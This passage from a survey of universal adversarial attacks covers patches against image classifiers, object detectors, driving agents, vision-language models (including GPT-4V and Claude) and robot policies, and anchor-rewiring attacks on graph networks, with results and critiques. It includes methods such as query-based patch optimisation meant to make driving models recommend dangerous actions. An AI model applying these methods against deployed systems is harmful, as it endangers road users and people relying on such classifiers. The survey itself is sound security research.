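Pintor and colleagues used the first approach to build a public test set. They trained ten patches of 50×50 pixels, each with its own target class, on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, with only 20 photographs per patch. They then pasted each patch into 5,000 other photographs at random angles and positions. Anyone can run a network on these 50,000 images to get a rough idea of how well it resists patches, without training an attack. (A later benchmark credits the dataset to Li and colleagues, but it is the work of Pintor's group.)

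The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give the share of images for which the target class was the network's top answer and the share for which it was among the top five.

| Network | Accuracy, no patch | Accuracy with patch | Target first | Target in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used in training) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% | 50.4% |
| ResNet-18 (used in training) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 73.9% |
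| SqueezeNet (used in training) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 86.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 32.6% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% | 31.7% |
| Three adversarially trained ResNet-50s | 53.5–64.1% | 38.5–49.5% | 0.3–0.5% | 1.7–2.6% |

The targeted attack succeeded on 26% to 61% of images on the surrogate networks, but only 2% to 11% on the three ordinary networks not used to train the patches. The patches still pushed these three networks toward the target class, though usually not enough to rank it first. GoogLeNet ranked the target class among the top five of 1,000 classes for about a third of the images.

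The patches look more successful as untargeted attacks, since they reduced accuracy on the three unseen networks by 20 to 28 points. Some of this drop comes from covering the object, because the patches were placed within 68 pixels of the centre in either direction. Pintor and colleagues also tested random patterns on all 127 networks and found that the trained patches did more harm, but they show the comparison only in a plot.

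Adversarial training almost always stopped the patches from making a model give the attacker's chosen label, but they still reduced accuracy by 13 to 16 points. Other changes to training had mixed results. Pintor and colleagues closely examined six networks trained on altered or additional photographs. One lost only six points and another lost 38.

Transfer can work much better with other surrogates and target classes. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trained patches on three VGG networks and got the target class in 32% to 49% of tests on five networks of other types. Patches trained on three ResNets succeeded in 26% to 52% of tests. Unlike most patches, these are meant to work only when the attacker aims ultrasound at the camera, which disturbs its stabilisation sensor and blurs the picture. A test counts as a success only if the patch fools the network with the blur and has no effect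 without it.

The choice of target class may explain some of the difference from ImageNet-Patch, which averages over ten classes. Even with full access to Inception v3, Zhu, Ji and colleagues had success rates ranging from over 99% for "traffic light" to 0.04% for "trolleybus".

### Hiding an object or creating one

An object detector makes many local predictions, each with a box, a score for how likely the box is to contain any object, $p_{\text{obj}}$, and a probability for each class, $p_t$. An attacker can try to suppress a detection or create a false one. For these two goals, Zhu, Ji and colleagues minimise

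$$L_{\text{hide}}=-\log\big(1-\max(p_{\text{obj}}\,p_t)\big),\qquad L_{\text{create}}=-\log(p_{\text{obj}}\,p_t)+\zeta L_{\text{reg}} .$$

To hide a stop sign, the patch has to lower the score of every prediction that would reveal it. Suppose three overlapping predictions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The loss depends only on the highest score, so training lowers the 0.9 until it falls below 0.6, then lowers whichever of the two is higher. The sign disappears only when all three scores are below the detector's threshold. To make the detector report a stop sign that isn't there, the patch needs only one high score, but the predicted box has to be in the right place. The term $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises a badly placed box, with weight $\zeta$.

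Each prediction depends mostly on nearby pixels, so Zhu, Ji and colleagues put their hiding patches on the object itself, covering about 20% of it. But patches can sometimes hide distant objects too. Pavlitskaya and colleagues suppressed YOLOv3's detections across a whole image, and Lovisotto and colleagues did the same to DETR by diverting its attention.

Detectors also differ in design. Faster R-CNN proposes regions and then classifies them, while the YOLO detectors do both in one pass. The table shows how often the patches of Zhu, Ji and colleagues worked on each detector when pasted into street scenes, with the hiding attack first and the creating attack second.

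| Trained on | Tested on Faster R-CNN | Tested on YOLOv3 | Tested on YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 85.8% / 97.9% | 43.7% / 31.2% | 42.8% / 46.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 63.8% / 34.9% | 98.9% / 99.1% | 86.2% / 87.1% |
| YOLOv5 | 70.1% / 61.5% | 78.6% / 93.8% | 93.8% / 99.8% |

Between the two YOLO detectors, success averages 86%. Between a YOLO detector and Faster R-CNN, it averages 49%.

Training on both types of detector should therefore help against a third detector. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested it on SSD, another one-pass detector. Their attack, AdvAD, places the patch at the centre of each object and lowers the average confidence of the detections. The table gives mean average precision on the MS-COCO photographs; a lower score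 means a stronger attack.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| AdvPatch, an older attack, trained on YOLOv5 | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| AdvAD, trained on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| AdvAD, trained on all three | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.7 |

AdvAD lowered SSD's score by 20 points more than the white patch did, compared with 30 points for YOLOv5 and 16 for Faster R-CNN. The patch was not trained on SSD, yet it lowered SSD's score more than that of Faster R-CNN, one of the surrogates used in training. Training the patch on SSD as well lowered SSD's score by only another 1.4 points.

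Zhu, Zhou and colleagues present their weighting of the surrogates as an important part of AdvAD. Each surrogate's loss $\mathcal L_m$ has a weight $\alpha_m$, which training adjusts by gradient descent. The derivative of $\sum_m\alpha_m\mathcal L_m$ with respect to $\alpha_m$ is $\mathcal L_m$, so the weight falls fastest for the detector with the largest loss, the one the patch has fooled least. That seems like the wrong direction for an attack that has to work on every detector. Removing the adjustment changed the scores by only 0.1 to 0.4 points, so AdvAD's benefit must come from something else, most likely training on two different types of detector.

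### From pasted patches to printed ones

These were all digital tests, in which the patch's pixels reach the network exactly as the attacker computed them. Printing a patch changes its colours, and filming it adds blur, glare and perspective. Zhu, Ji and colleagues tested real prints, using a stop sign with hiding patches attached and 60×60 cm boards printed with creating patches. A small autonomous vehicle drove toward them at 5 km/h, with a phone on the front to film the approach and an ultrasound source beside the phone.

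On the detector used in training, the printed hiding patches worked in 100% of frames and the printed creating patches in 86.4%. On other detectors, the figures were 98.3% and 64.2%. The digital patches averaged 64.2% and 59.1% when transferred to other detectors, so the printed patches look more successful.

But the two sets of figures measure different things. For each film of about 300 frames, the researchers report only the best 150 consecutive frames, which probably leaves out many frames where the patch was too far away to work. The digital rate covers all the test images, and an attack counts as a success only if the patch is also harmless without the blur.

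Blur alone hid the stop sign in only 3.3% of frames, so the adversarial sticker clearly matters. But the comparison doesn't include an ordinary sticker under the same blur, so the adversarial one may have worked partly by covering the sign's features. That would also explain why the hiding attack transferred so well.

Other printed tests provide even less evidence of how much success is lost. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues report high success for AdvAD in real scenes but give only photographs, no success rates. Athalye and colleagues tested both digital and printed objects but printed only two, a turtle and a baseball. A useful estimate would need many prints, with the same patches and scoring rule used in the digital and printed tests.

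### When the target is a whole driving system

An error in one frame doesn't usually make a car stop, because its software combines information over time and a false detection may disappear before it affects the brakes. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) measured this gap between detection and braking in CARLA, a driving simulator, using pedestrians' T-shirts meant to make a car stop for a stop sign that wasn't there.

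To disguise the pattern, they started from a picture of a red camellia, which resembles a stop sign in colour and shape. They trained the patch on YOLOv5 with the method of Brown and colleagues, adding a penalty for changing the original picture too much. YOLOv5 then detected a stop sign at the patch in 32.6% of new images, compared with 0.7% for the unaltered flower.

The target was SimLingo, a driving agent that describes the scene in words and converts the description into steering and braking. It was the only one of 27 available agents that reliably obeyed stop signs. A patch on one T-shirt was too small to stop the car unless the pedestrian was unrealistically large. So the researchers split the pattern between two pedestrians, whose shirts lined up from the camera's viewpoint, and had them walk beside the car to stay in view longer. The table shows how often the car stopped for a supposed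 stop sign in ten runs.

| On the T-shirts | One pedestrian, standing or walking | Two standing | Two walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flower | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with adversarial pattern | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The results support the claim that movement matters, since the patch stopped the car in five runs with walking pedestrians and in none with standing ones. They don't show that the adversarial pattern transferred. The car stopped in five of ten runs with the pattern and three of ten with the unaltered flower, and a gap at least that large would occur about 65% of the time if the pattern made no difference (Fisher's exact test). SimLingo also reported stop signs slightly more often with the unaltered flower (23.0 times per run) than with the pattern (22.3). Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that the attack transferred to a new model, but the red flower alone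 may have caused the stops.

### Driving models that describe the road

SimLingo is one of a growing number of driving systems built on vision-language models, which take images as input and produce text. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested whether patches transfer between three of these systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. The three use different vision networks and pass visual information to the language model in different ways.

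In one CARLA scenario, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and the patch fills an advertisement on a bus shelter. It covers about 5% to 7% of the image's width when the car is ten metres from the crossing, and is meant to make the model recommend driving on. In a second scenario, a billboard is meant to make a car on a motorway turn right into a barrier.

Since the models answer in free text, the loss compares meanings instead of class scores. CLIP, a network that represents text and images as lists of numbers, encodes both the model's answer and a target sentence saying that the driver should accelerate. The loss is

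$$L=1-\frac{e_{\text{generated}}\cdot e_{\text{target}}}{\|e_{\text{generated}}\|\,\|e_{\text{target}}\|},$$

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. The attackers have no gradients, so they estimate them from queries:

1. Draw 20 random patterns of noise.
2. Add each one to the current patch, subtract it in a second copy, and get the model's answer to both.
3. Move the patch toward the noise that lowered the loss and away from the noise that raised it.
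4. Repeat 150 times, for a total of about 6,000 queries.

The table shows how often each model recommended the dangerous action at the crossing.

| Patch trained on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| All three | 64.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% |

Every patch still worked on more than half of the frames when applied to another model, and the motorway results were similar. These patches transferred much better than ImageNet-Patch did between classifiers. Surprisingly, the patch trained on LeapVAD alone did better on every model than the patch trained on all three, although the differences on Dolphins and OmniDrive are small.

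The success rates Fernandez and colleagues report don't support their main explanation for the transfer, which is that the models have similar vision networks. Dolphins and LeapVAD both use networks related to CLIP, but LeapVAD's patch worked better on OmniDrive than on Dolphins, and OmniDrive's patch worked better on LeapVAD than Dolphins' patch did. The paper's summary measure obscures this pattern. It is supposed to be a patch's success rate on a new model divided by its success rate on the model it was trained on, which gives 1.01 for LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive. The paper lists 0.85, which comes from dividing by the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch.

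The results tables also give no baseline for the high rates. They omit how often each model recommends the dangerous action without a patch, which the researchers measured, and they include no test with an ordinary advertisement. Each rate comes from five simulated approaches, with eight to 12 frames from each. A success means the model recommended the dangerous action in one frame, so these rates aren't comparable with the number of times SimLingo's car stopped.

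### One patch for every image and question

The patches in these driving tests had to work in only two settings, but a universal patch for a general vision-language model has to work on any photograph. Parekh's attack on the captioning model BLIP shows this is possible with full access to the model. Parekh optimised the same tiles over a small set of photographs to make BLIP produce "a picture of a" followed by a chosen word.

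The success rate of 94% to 96% was for seven tiles. It fell to 78% to 89% with five tiles and 46% to 61% with three. With only three tiles, success also depended on the word, from 80% for "bottle" to zero for "freak". Seven tiles contain 1,792 pixels, whereas a version that scattered the changes across the image needed 30,000 to 50,000 for a similar effect. The test photographs came from a different collection than the training ones, but Parekh didn't test the attack on any other model.

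An attacker who sees only the text a model outputs has a harder task. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026), Ai, Chen and colleagues divide each image into 49 cells and black out one at a time to see which changes the answer most. They then add noise to the most sensitive cell, adjust it through repeated queries, and move on to the next cell if necessary, up to four cells. In most tests, no pixel value may change by more than 16 out of 255, so the noise is a faint local perturbation and not a patch in the strict sense.

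Ai and colleagues score the attack by how similar the model's answer is to a target text, such as "Unknown", on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores for four open models ranged from 0.37 to 0.52 on clean images and from 0.80 to 0.88 on attacked ones. On two older commercial models, GPT-4V and Claude 3.5, the attack scored 0.76 and 0.77, just below their success threshold of 0.8. All of these attacks were computed separately for each image.

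When they used the same cells and noise for all images, the attack needed more queries and ended with lower scores, though they give these results only in charts. They attribute this to different images having different sensitive regions. Another of their experiments supports this explanation, because choosing the cells at random for each image, instead of by sensitivity, reduced the scores on MS-COCO from 0.80–0.88 to 0.67–0.74. They also chose the shared cells by averaging over the test images, so the attack would probably do even worse on new images.

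A universal attack is still possible when sensitive regions differ, since Parekh's tiles stayed in the same places on every photograph and nearly always worked. Much of the difficulty Ai and colleagues had may come from the tight limit on pixel changes and from having only the model's answers, whereas Parekh could use BLIP's gradients.

### Robots

Researchers have begun to test universal patches on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The patch has to disrupt a sequence of actions, and each wrong movement changes the next camera image.

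In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) say that most earlier patches for these models fit a single model too closely to work on another. To avoid this, they train one patch on internal features that different models are likely to share. They report that the patch transfers to other models, tasks and camera angles, including in runs with physical robots.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) also attacks internal features, but much later in the computation. Its loss acts on the last representation in a robot model's action module before the model converts it into a movement. The attacker places the printed patch under an object to disrupt the robot's handling of it, and can target another object just by moving the patch. The tests cover five robot-control models and four sets of tasks, and the paper reports that the patch also works on models the attacker had no access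 to.

A flat patch is hard to see from the side, so *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) wraps the pattern around a sphere and puts it in the robot's workspace. The attack uses only the model's outputs and counts as successful if the robot fails its task. An unfamiliar ball could cause some failures regardless of its pattern, so a plain sphere in the same position would be a useful control.

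## Universal attacks on graphs by rewiring links to existing nodes

The patches in the preceding sections are all blocks of pixels, whereas a graph consists of nodes and the links between them. The nodes might be papers linked by citations, as in a citation network, or accounts linked by friendships, as in a social network. Nodes often have features too, such as a list of the words in a paper. A common task is to predict a node's class, such as a paper's topic or whether an account belongs to a fraudster.

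An $n\times n$ adjacency matrix $A$ records the links among $n$ nodes. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share a link and 0 if they don't. A second matrix, $X$, holds the features, with one row per node.

### How a graph network classifies a node

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. The standard one, the graph convolutional network (GCN), usually does this in two layers:

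$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

Row $i$ of $Z$ gives the class probabilities for node $i$. The network learns the weights $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, so its own features also count. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds each node's number of links plus one, written $\tilde d_i$ for node $i$.

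Multiplying by $\hat A$ replaces the features of node $i$ with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours:

$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\mathcal N(i)\cup\{i\}}\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}} .$$

A neighbour with few links gets more weight in the sum than one with many. The second layer repeats the sum on the first layer's results, so the prediction for a node depends on everything up to two links away.

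This works well when neighbours tend to belong to the same class. *GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 81% of links in Cora, a citation network that most of these studies use, join papers of the same class. Relying on neighbours also makes the model vulnerable, because an attacker can change the prediction for a node by giving it different neighbours, without touching its features.

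### What takes the place of the patch

In *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Zang, Xie and colleagues (2020) used this weakness to build a universal attack called GUA. The attacker controls a few existing nodes, such as hijacked accounts, called anchor nodes. To attack a victim node, the attacker flips its link to every anchor, adding the link if it is missing and removing it if it exists. The anchors are the same for every victim.

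| Patch attack on images | GUA |
|---|---|
| The photograph | The victim node with its links |
| A pixel | A possible link, present or absent |
| The patch | The fixed set of anchor nodes |
| The patch's area | The number of anchors |
| Pasting the patch in | Flipping the links between the victim and the anchors |
| Training photographs | Labelled nodes of the same graph |

Flipping links differs from applying a patch because a patch overwrites whatever was beneath it, while the result of a flip depends on whether the link already existed. This hardly matters in a sparse graph, where a flip almost always adds a link. In Cora, only about 0.14% of all pairs of nodes share a link, so a typical victim has roughly a 1% chance of already being linked to one of eight given anchors.

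A more important difference is the scope of "universal". Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker works on photographs from anywhere, whereas GUA is universal only across the nodes of the graph for which the attacker computed it, because its anchors are particular nodes in that graph and have no counterpart in another.

### How GUA finds the anchors

GUA is a white-box evasion attack on a trained GCN. The attacker looks for an attack vector $p$ with one entry per node, 1 for an anchor and 0 for any other node. To attack victim $i$, she puts $p$ into row $i$ and column $i$ of a matrix $P$ that is otherwise zero, and computes the altered graph

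$$A'=(\mathbf 1-P)\circ A+P\circ(\mathbf 1_0-A).$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, $\mathbf 1$ is a matrix of ones, and $\mathbf 1_0$ is the same matrix with zeros on the diagonal, which prevents a node from gaining a link to itself. The first term keeps the links that the attack doesn't target, and the second flips the rest. For a single pair with link value $a$ and attack entry $p_j$, the formula reduces to $a'=a+p_j(1-2a)$. If $p_j=1$, a 0 becomes 1 and a 1 becomes 0. If $p_j=0.3$, a 0 becomes 0.3 and a 1 becomes 0.7.

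Real graphs have no fractional links, but the fractions allow the attacker to use gradients, which need quantities that vary smoothly. She lets the entries of $p$ vary between 0 and 1 during the search and rounds them afterwards:

1. Start with $p=0$, which means no anchors.
2. Take the next labelled training node $i$ and check whether flipping its links according to $p$ already changes its predicted class. If so, skip it.
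3. If not, use a DeepFool step to find the smallest addition $\Delta p$ that changes the class.
4. Add $\Delta p$ to $p$, rescale $p$ to a fixed length $\xi$, and clip every entry to the range from 0 to 1.
5. After a full pass, round every entry to 1 if it exceeds 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. Stop if the anchors now change the class of more than 90% of training nodes, or after 100 passes.

This is the loop that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for images, with clipping and rounding added to produce a valid set of links. The attacker can't choose the number of anchors directly but can limit it through $\xi$. Each anchor's entry has to exceed 0.5 and so adds more than 0.25 to the squared length of $p$, which limits the number of anchors to at most $4\xi^2$. For $\xi=4$ the limit is 64, though the search typically ended with about eight.

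Without clipping, the attack sometimes fails completely. Zang and colleagues found that in several random trials the success rate dropped to zero because some entries of $p$ had become strongly negative. Suppose ten promising anchors have entries of 1 and a single other node has an entry of −40. The length of $p$ is then about 40, and rescaling it to 4 shrinks the ten promising entries to about 0.1. They all round to 0, which leaves no anchors. Clipping resets negative entries to 0 after every update, so they can't build up.

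### Success on three graphs

Zang and colleagues tested GUA on two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer, and on Pol.Blogs, a network of political blogs. They repeated each experiment ten times.

| | Cora | Citeseer | Pol.Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,708 | 3,327 | 1,222 |
| Links | 5,278 | 4,676 | 16,714 |
| Mean degree | 3.9 | 2.8 | 27.4 |
| Classes | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Accuracy of the GCN | 81.4% | 70.4% | 94.3% |
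| Anchors, on average | 7.9 | 7.7 | 26.6 |
| Success rate of GUA | 84.2% | 77.1% | 43.1% |

The search counts successes by the same rule as the fooling ratio for images, so any change in the predicted class counts.

The attack generalises well from few examples. On Cora, the search used 140 labelled nodes, and the test covered 1,000 others. When each pass of the search used only a random 5% of the training nodes, or seven nodes, the success rate was still 79.9%. The rate fell more on the other two graphs, to 65.2% and 30.8%.

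Adding anchors raises the success rate, but by smaller and smaller amounts. On Cora, an average of 4.4 anchors succeeded against 75.6% of victims, and the rate levelled off at just under 90% as $\xi$ grew. In one trial, six anchors reached 80.5%. Zang, Chen and Yuan (2023), in *GUAP*, reran GUA as a comparison for their own attack, which adds new nodes. GUA reached 86.5% with 29 anchors on Cora and 48.4% with 45 on Pol.Blogs, only a few points more than with the smaller sets.

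Deleting anchors from a finished set of eight steadily lowered the success rate, so none of them was redundant. With half of them deleted, the success rate was still fairly high.

These rates are for attacks on one victim at a time. An attacker who rewired all 1,000 test nodes at once would give every anchor 1,000 new links, and the GCN divides a neighbour's contribution by $\sqrt{\tilde d_j}$. For an anchor with four original links, $\tilde d_j$ is 6 when it attacks one victim and 1,005 when it attacks them all, so its influence on each victim in the first layer would shrink to about a thirteenth. The anchors' own features would also mix with those of their victims. GUA suits an attacker who wants to target a few nodes in a large graph, and the experiments don't show that eight accounts could corrupt the predictions for a whole network at once.

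### How much the search adds

In the comparison with simpler attacks, all the methods that use a fixed set of anchors had about as many anchors as GUA.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pol.Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUA | 84.2% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| Most confidently classified nodes of one class | 79.6% | 73.5% | 36.1% |
| Random nodes of one class | 62.6% | 54.5% | 32.5% |
| Random nodes among the 10% with the most links | 26.7% | 51.7% | 17.3% |
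| Random nodes | 22.0% | 26.6% | 17.6% |
| FGA (new links chosen for each victim) | 89.7% | 84.8% | 57.7% |
| Nettack (new links and features chosen for each victim) | 86.1% | 77.1% | 76.9% |

Random anchors do badly, and adding hundreds of them doesn't help. Even with a thousand, the success rate on Cora stayed below 40%. Taking the anchors from one class nearly triples the rate on Cora, and taking the nodes that the GCN assigns to that class most confidently brings it within five points of GUA. This method needs only the GCN's class probabilities, not gradients or a search. Zang and colleagues present the remaining gap as evidence that GUA uses information beyond the class. That is fair, but an attacker can achieve most of GUA's success rate without the optimisation.

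FGA and Nettack, which compute a separate attack for each victim, do only slightly better than GUA or about the same on Cora and Citeseer, so a universal attack gives up little effectiveness. FGA repeatedly flips the link with the largest gradient, recomputing the gradients after each flip. Nettack chooses greedily between changes to links and features. Both need a separate set of anchors for each victim. Across all victims, FGA used 1,406 different nodes on Cora and 1,359 on Citeseer. With GUA, an attacker who has to hijack the accounts she links from would need only eight.

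### Other models

Zang and colleagues then used the anchors computed on the GCN to attack three other methods. GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. DeepWalk and node2vec take random walks along the links and use them to compute a list of numbers for each node, from which a classifier predicts the node's class.

| | GCN | GAT | DeepWalk | node2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
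| Cora | 84.2% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% |
| Citeseer | 77.1% | 77.0% | 81.7% | 74.1% |
| Pol.Blogs | 43.1% | 38.9% | 33.2% | 41.6% |

On the citation networks, the attack works almost as well on the other models as on the GCN, and DeepWalk is even slightly more vulnerable. Image patches rarely transfer this well, as the results for ImageNet-Patch show. GUA probably transfers because it changes the victim's neighbourhood, which all four methods largely use to classify a node, rather than exploiting a quirk of the GCN's weights.

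However, the figures for DeepWalk and node2vec need a second run on the unattacked graph as a control, which the comparison doesn't include. Both methods rely on random walks, so some predictions might change between runs even without an attack.

### Why the anchors share a class

The anchors nearly always come from one class, even though the search doesn't use their classes. Zang and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 when all the anchors have the same class and grows as they spread over more classes. The entropy averaged 0.1 on Cora and Citeseer and exactly 0 on Pol.Blogs.

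Of the nodes whose predictions GUA changed, 99.9% moved to the anchors' class. On Cora, the attack changed the prediction for 96.5% of nodes outside that class and for none of the nodes already in it. The overall rate of 84.2% therefore implies that about an eighth of the test nodes were already in the anchors' class. GUA is formally an untargeted attack, but it behaves like a targeted one with the anchors' class as its target. Universal perturbations for images similarly moved most photographs to a few dominant labels.

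A simplified GCN that takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours shows why. A Cora node of average degree has four neighbours, so with the node itself the average covers five nodes. Eight anchors bring the total to 13 and supply

$$\frac{8}{4+8+1}=\frac{8}{13}\approx 62\%$$

of the weight. If all eight belong to one class, that class outweighs everything else the GCN has to go on, even if the victim and its four neighbours all belong to another. Eight random anchors would be spread over seven classes, with roughly one in each, and the victim's own class would stay ahead.

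A node of average degree in Pol.Blogs has 27 neighbours, and eight anchors there supply only

$$\frac{8}{27+8+1}=\frac{8}{36}\approx 22\% .$$

Reaching a share of roughly half takes 27 anchors, about as many as GUA used on that graph. These shares are approximate, because the real GCN weights neighbours by degree and averages twice, but they explain why the same method needs over three times as many anchors on Pol.Blogs and still does worse.

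Zang and colleagues give a similar explanation but say that each Cora node has two neighbours on average. Two is about the number of links per node (5,278 links divided by 2,708 nodes). Each link counts as a neighbour for both nodes it joins, so the average number of neighbours is twice that, about 3.9.

The calculation also suggests that the attack's size is better measured by the anchors' share of a victim's neighbourhood, which the GCN uses to classify the victim, than by their share of all nodes. Six anchors are only 0.2% of the nodes in Cora, but they make up more than half of a typical victim's neighbourhood after the attack, so GUA is closer to a sticker that covers most of a photograph than to a small patch.

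*Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation* (2023) indirectly supports this account. It reports that adding links between nodes of different classes causes more errors than deleting links between nodes of the same class, and in a sparse graph, almost all of GUA's changes are added links.

On Pol.Blogs, which has two classes, GUA must have moved nodes both into and out of the anchors' class. Its success rate did level off at 52.3%, near the limit of about half for an attack that can only pull nodes in, while Nettack, which can push each node in either direction, reached 76.9%. But moving 43% of all nodes from one of two equal classes to the other would lower the entropy of the predicted classes by about 0.44, and Zang and colleagues measured a drop of only 0.07. This suggests that a fair number of nodes left the anchors' class, possibly because victims in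 such a dense graph often already have links to some of the anchors, and flipping removes them.

### Nodes with many neighbours

If the anchors change a node's prediction by outnumbering its other neighbours, nodes with many neighbours should be harder to fool. On Cora, the nodes that GUA fooled had an average degree of 4.29, and those it did not fool had an average of 7.08. Some of that gap could have another cause, since every node in the anchors' class counts as not fooled, whatever its degree.

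*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, retesting seven attacks under one protocol. These included Nettack, FGA and a naive baseline that picks links by degree and features, but not GUA. Studies of such attacks commonly choose 40 victims: the ten nodes that the model classifies with the widest margin, the ten with the narrowest, and 20 at random. In most graphs, this yields few nodes with many links. Ngo and colleagues added the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest. On the high-degree nodes of three citation networks, the attacks caused errors in only 5% to 28% of cases, although none of the models had a defence.

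Ngo and colleagues conclude that tests on small, sparse graphs such as Cora overstate both the power of the attacks and the fragility of the networks. This applies especially to GUA because it uses the same number of anchors for every victim. The attacks they tested changed at most five links per victim, so eight anchors might do somewhat better against their high-degree nodes. But eight more contacts would make little difference for a person who already has 500.

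GUA also depends on the tendency of neighbours to share a class. Alom and colleagues found that 74% of links in Citeseer and 91% in Pol.Blogs join nodes of the same class. Results for other attacks don't carry over to graphs where neighbours usually have different classes. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack was the best of seven attacks on citation networks but the second worst on two such graphs. Nobody appears to have tried GUA on a graph of this kind.

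### Whether the victim has really changed class

An adversarial example is supposed to leave the true answer unchanged. Anyone can confirm this for a photograph by looking at it, but nobody can check a graph this way. If a node with four neighbours gains eight new ones from another class, the best answer may have changed too, in which case the GCN's new prediction would be correct.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) tested this suspicion quantitatively in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. They generated artificial graphs by a known random process, so they could calculate the most probable class of any node from its features and links. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes share a link with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they don't, which gives roughly as many links per node as in Cora. The features come from two overlapping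 bell curves, one for each class, whose centres lie $K$ standard deviations apart.

In such a graph, each link is evidence about a node's class, because a node in class B is $0.63/0.15=4.2$ times as likely as a node in class A to link to a class B node. Based on its links alone, a node with three links into A and one into B belongs to A with odds of $4.2^{3-1}$, or about 18 to 1. Adding three links into B is enough to make B the more likely class. Adding eight gives the node nine links into B and three into A, which raises the odds for B to $4.2^{6}$, or about 5,500 to 1, so even an ideal classifier would change its answer.

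Gosch and colleagues added links from test nodes to nodes of the other class and counted how often the most probable class changed.

| $K$ | Accuracy from features alone | 1 new link | 2 new links | 4 new links | Degree + 2 new links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 66.6% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 25.7% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 9.1% |

GUA gives a typical Cora node about eight new links, two more than the limit in the last column. If the words in a Cora paper are as weak a guide to its topic as the features are for $K=1$, the most probable class would also have changed in nearly all of GUA's successes, but if they are as informative as for $K=5$, it would have changed in few of them. The process that generates a real graph is unknown, so we can't determine exactly which row applies.

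Gosch and colleagues still find real adversarial examples on graphs. They count a change to the graph as adversarial if the classifier was right beforehand and its prediction changes even though the most probable class does not. The same attack budgets that change the most probable class in some cases produce such examples in others. The researchers were surprised by the reverse error, which they call over-robustness, where a network's prediction stays the same after the most probable class has changed. With $K=0.5$, over-robustness accounted for 30.3% of a GCN's apparent robustness to a weak attack.

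They found signs of it on real data too. In Cora-ML, a related citation network, at least half of the nodes with a single link kept their predicted class through more than ten changes, even though all the new links led to one other class. The attack was deliberately weak, linking each victim to nodes with features very similar to its own. A GCN therefore doesn't simply count the classes of a node's neighbours, and the choice of anchors matters. The baselines for GUA also support this, since random nodes of one class fooled the GCN on 62.6% of Cora victims and GUA's anchors on 84.2%. The success that random nodes can match may be largely a reasonable response to new evidence, while GUA's additional success looks more like a weakness of the GCN.

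Another reply, which doesn't depend on numbers, is that the ideal classifier in these experiments treats every link as genuine evidence produced by the same process, and an attacker's links are not. A paper on neural networks keeps its topic after someone tampers with the citation database, and a fraudster remains a fraudster after befriending eight respectable people. The attack therefore harms anyone who relies on the prediction, even if the ideal classifier would have made the same mistake.

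The objection changes the explanation for the classifier's errors. Better training might fix a classifier that weighs its neighbours badly. But if the errors come from treating false links as real, any other classifier that relies on the links will make the same errors, which is consistent with how easily GUA's anchors transfer. A defence would then have to check the links themselves or rely more on features that the attacker can't change.

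### Few successors

Rewiring attacks that use one fixed set of anchors for every victim have remained rare. Zang, Chen and Yuan found little to compare theirs with in 2023, and later examples are hard to find. Several newer attacks share part of the idea, and some are called "universal" in a different sense.

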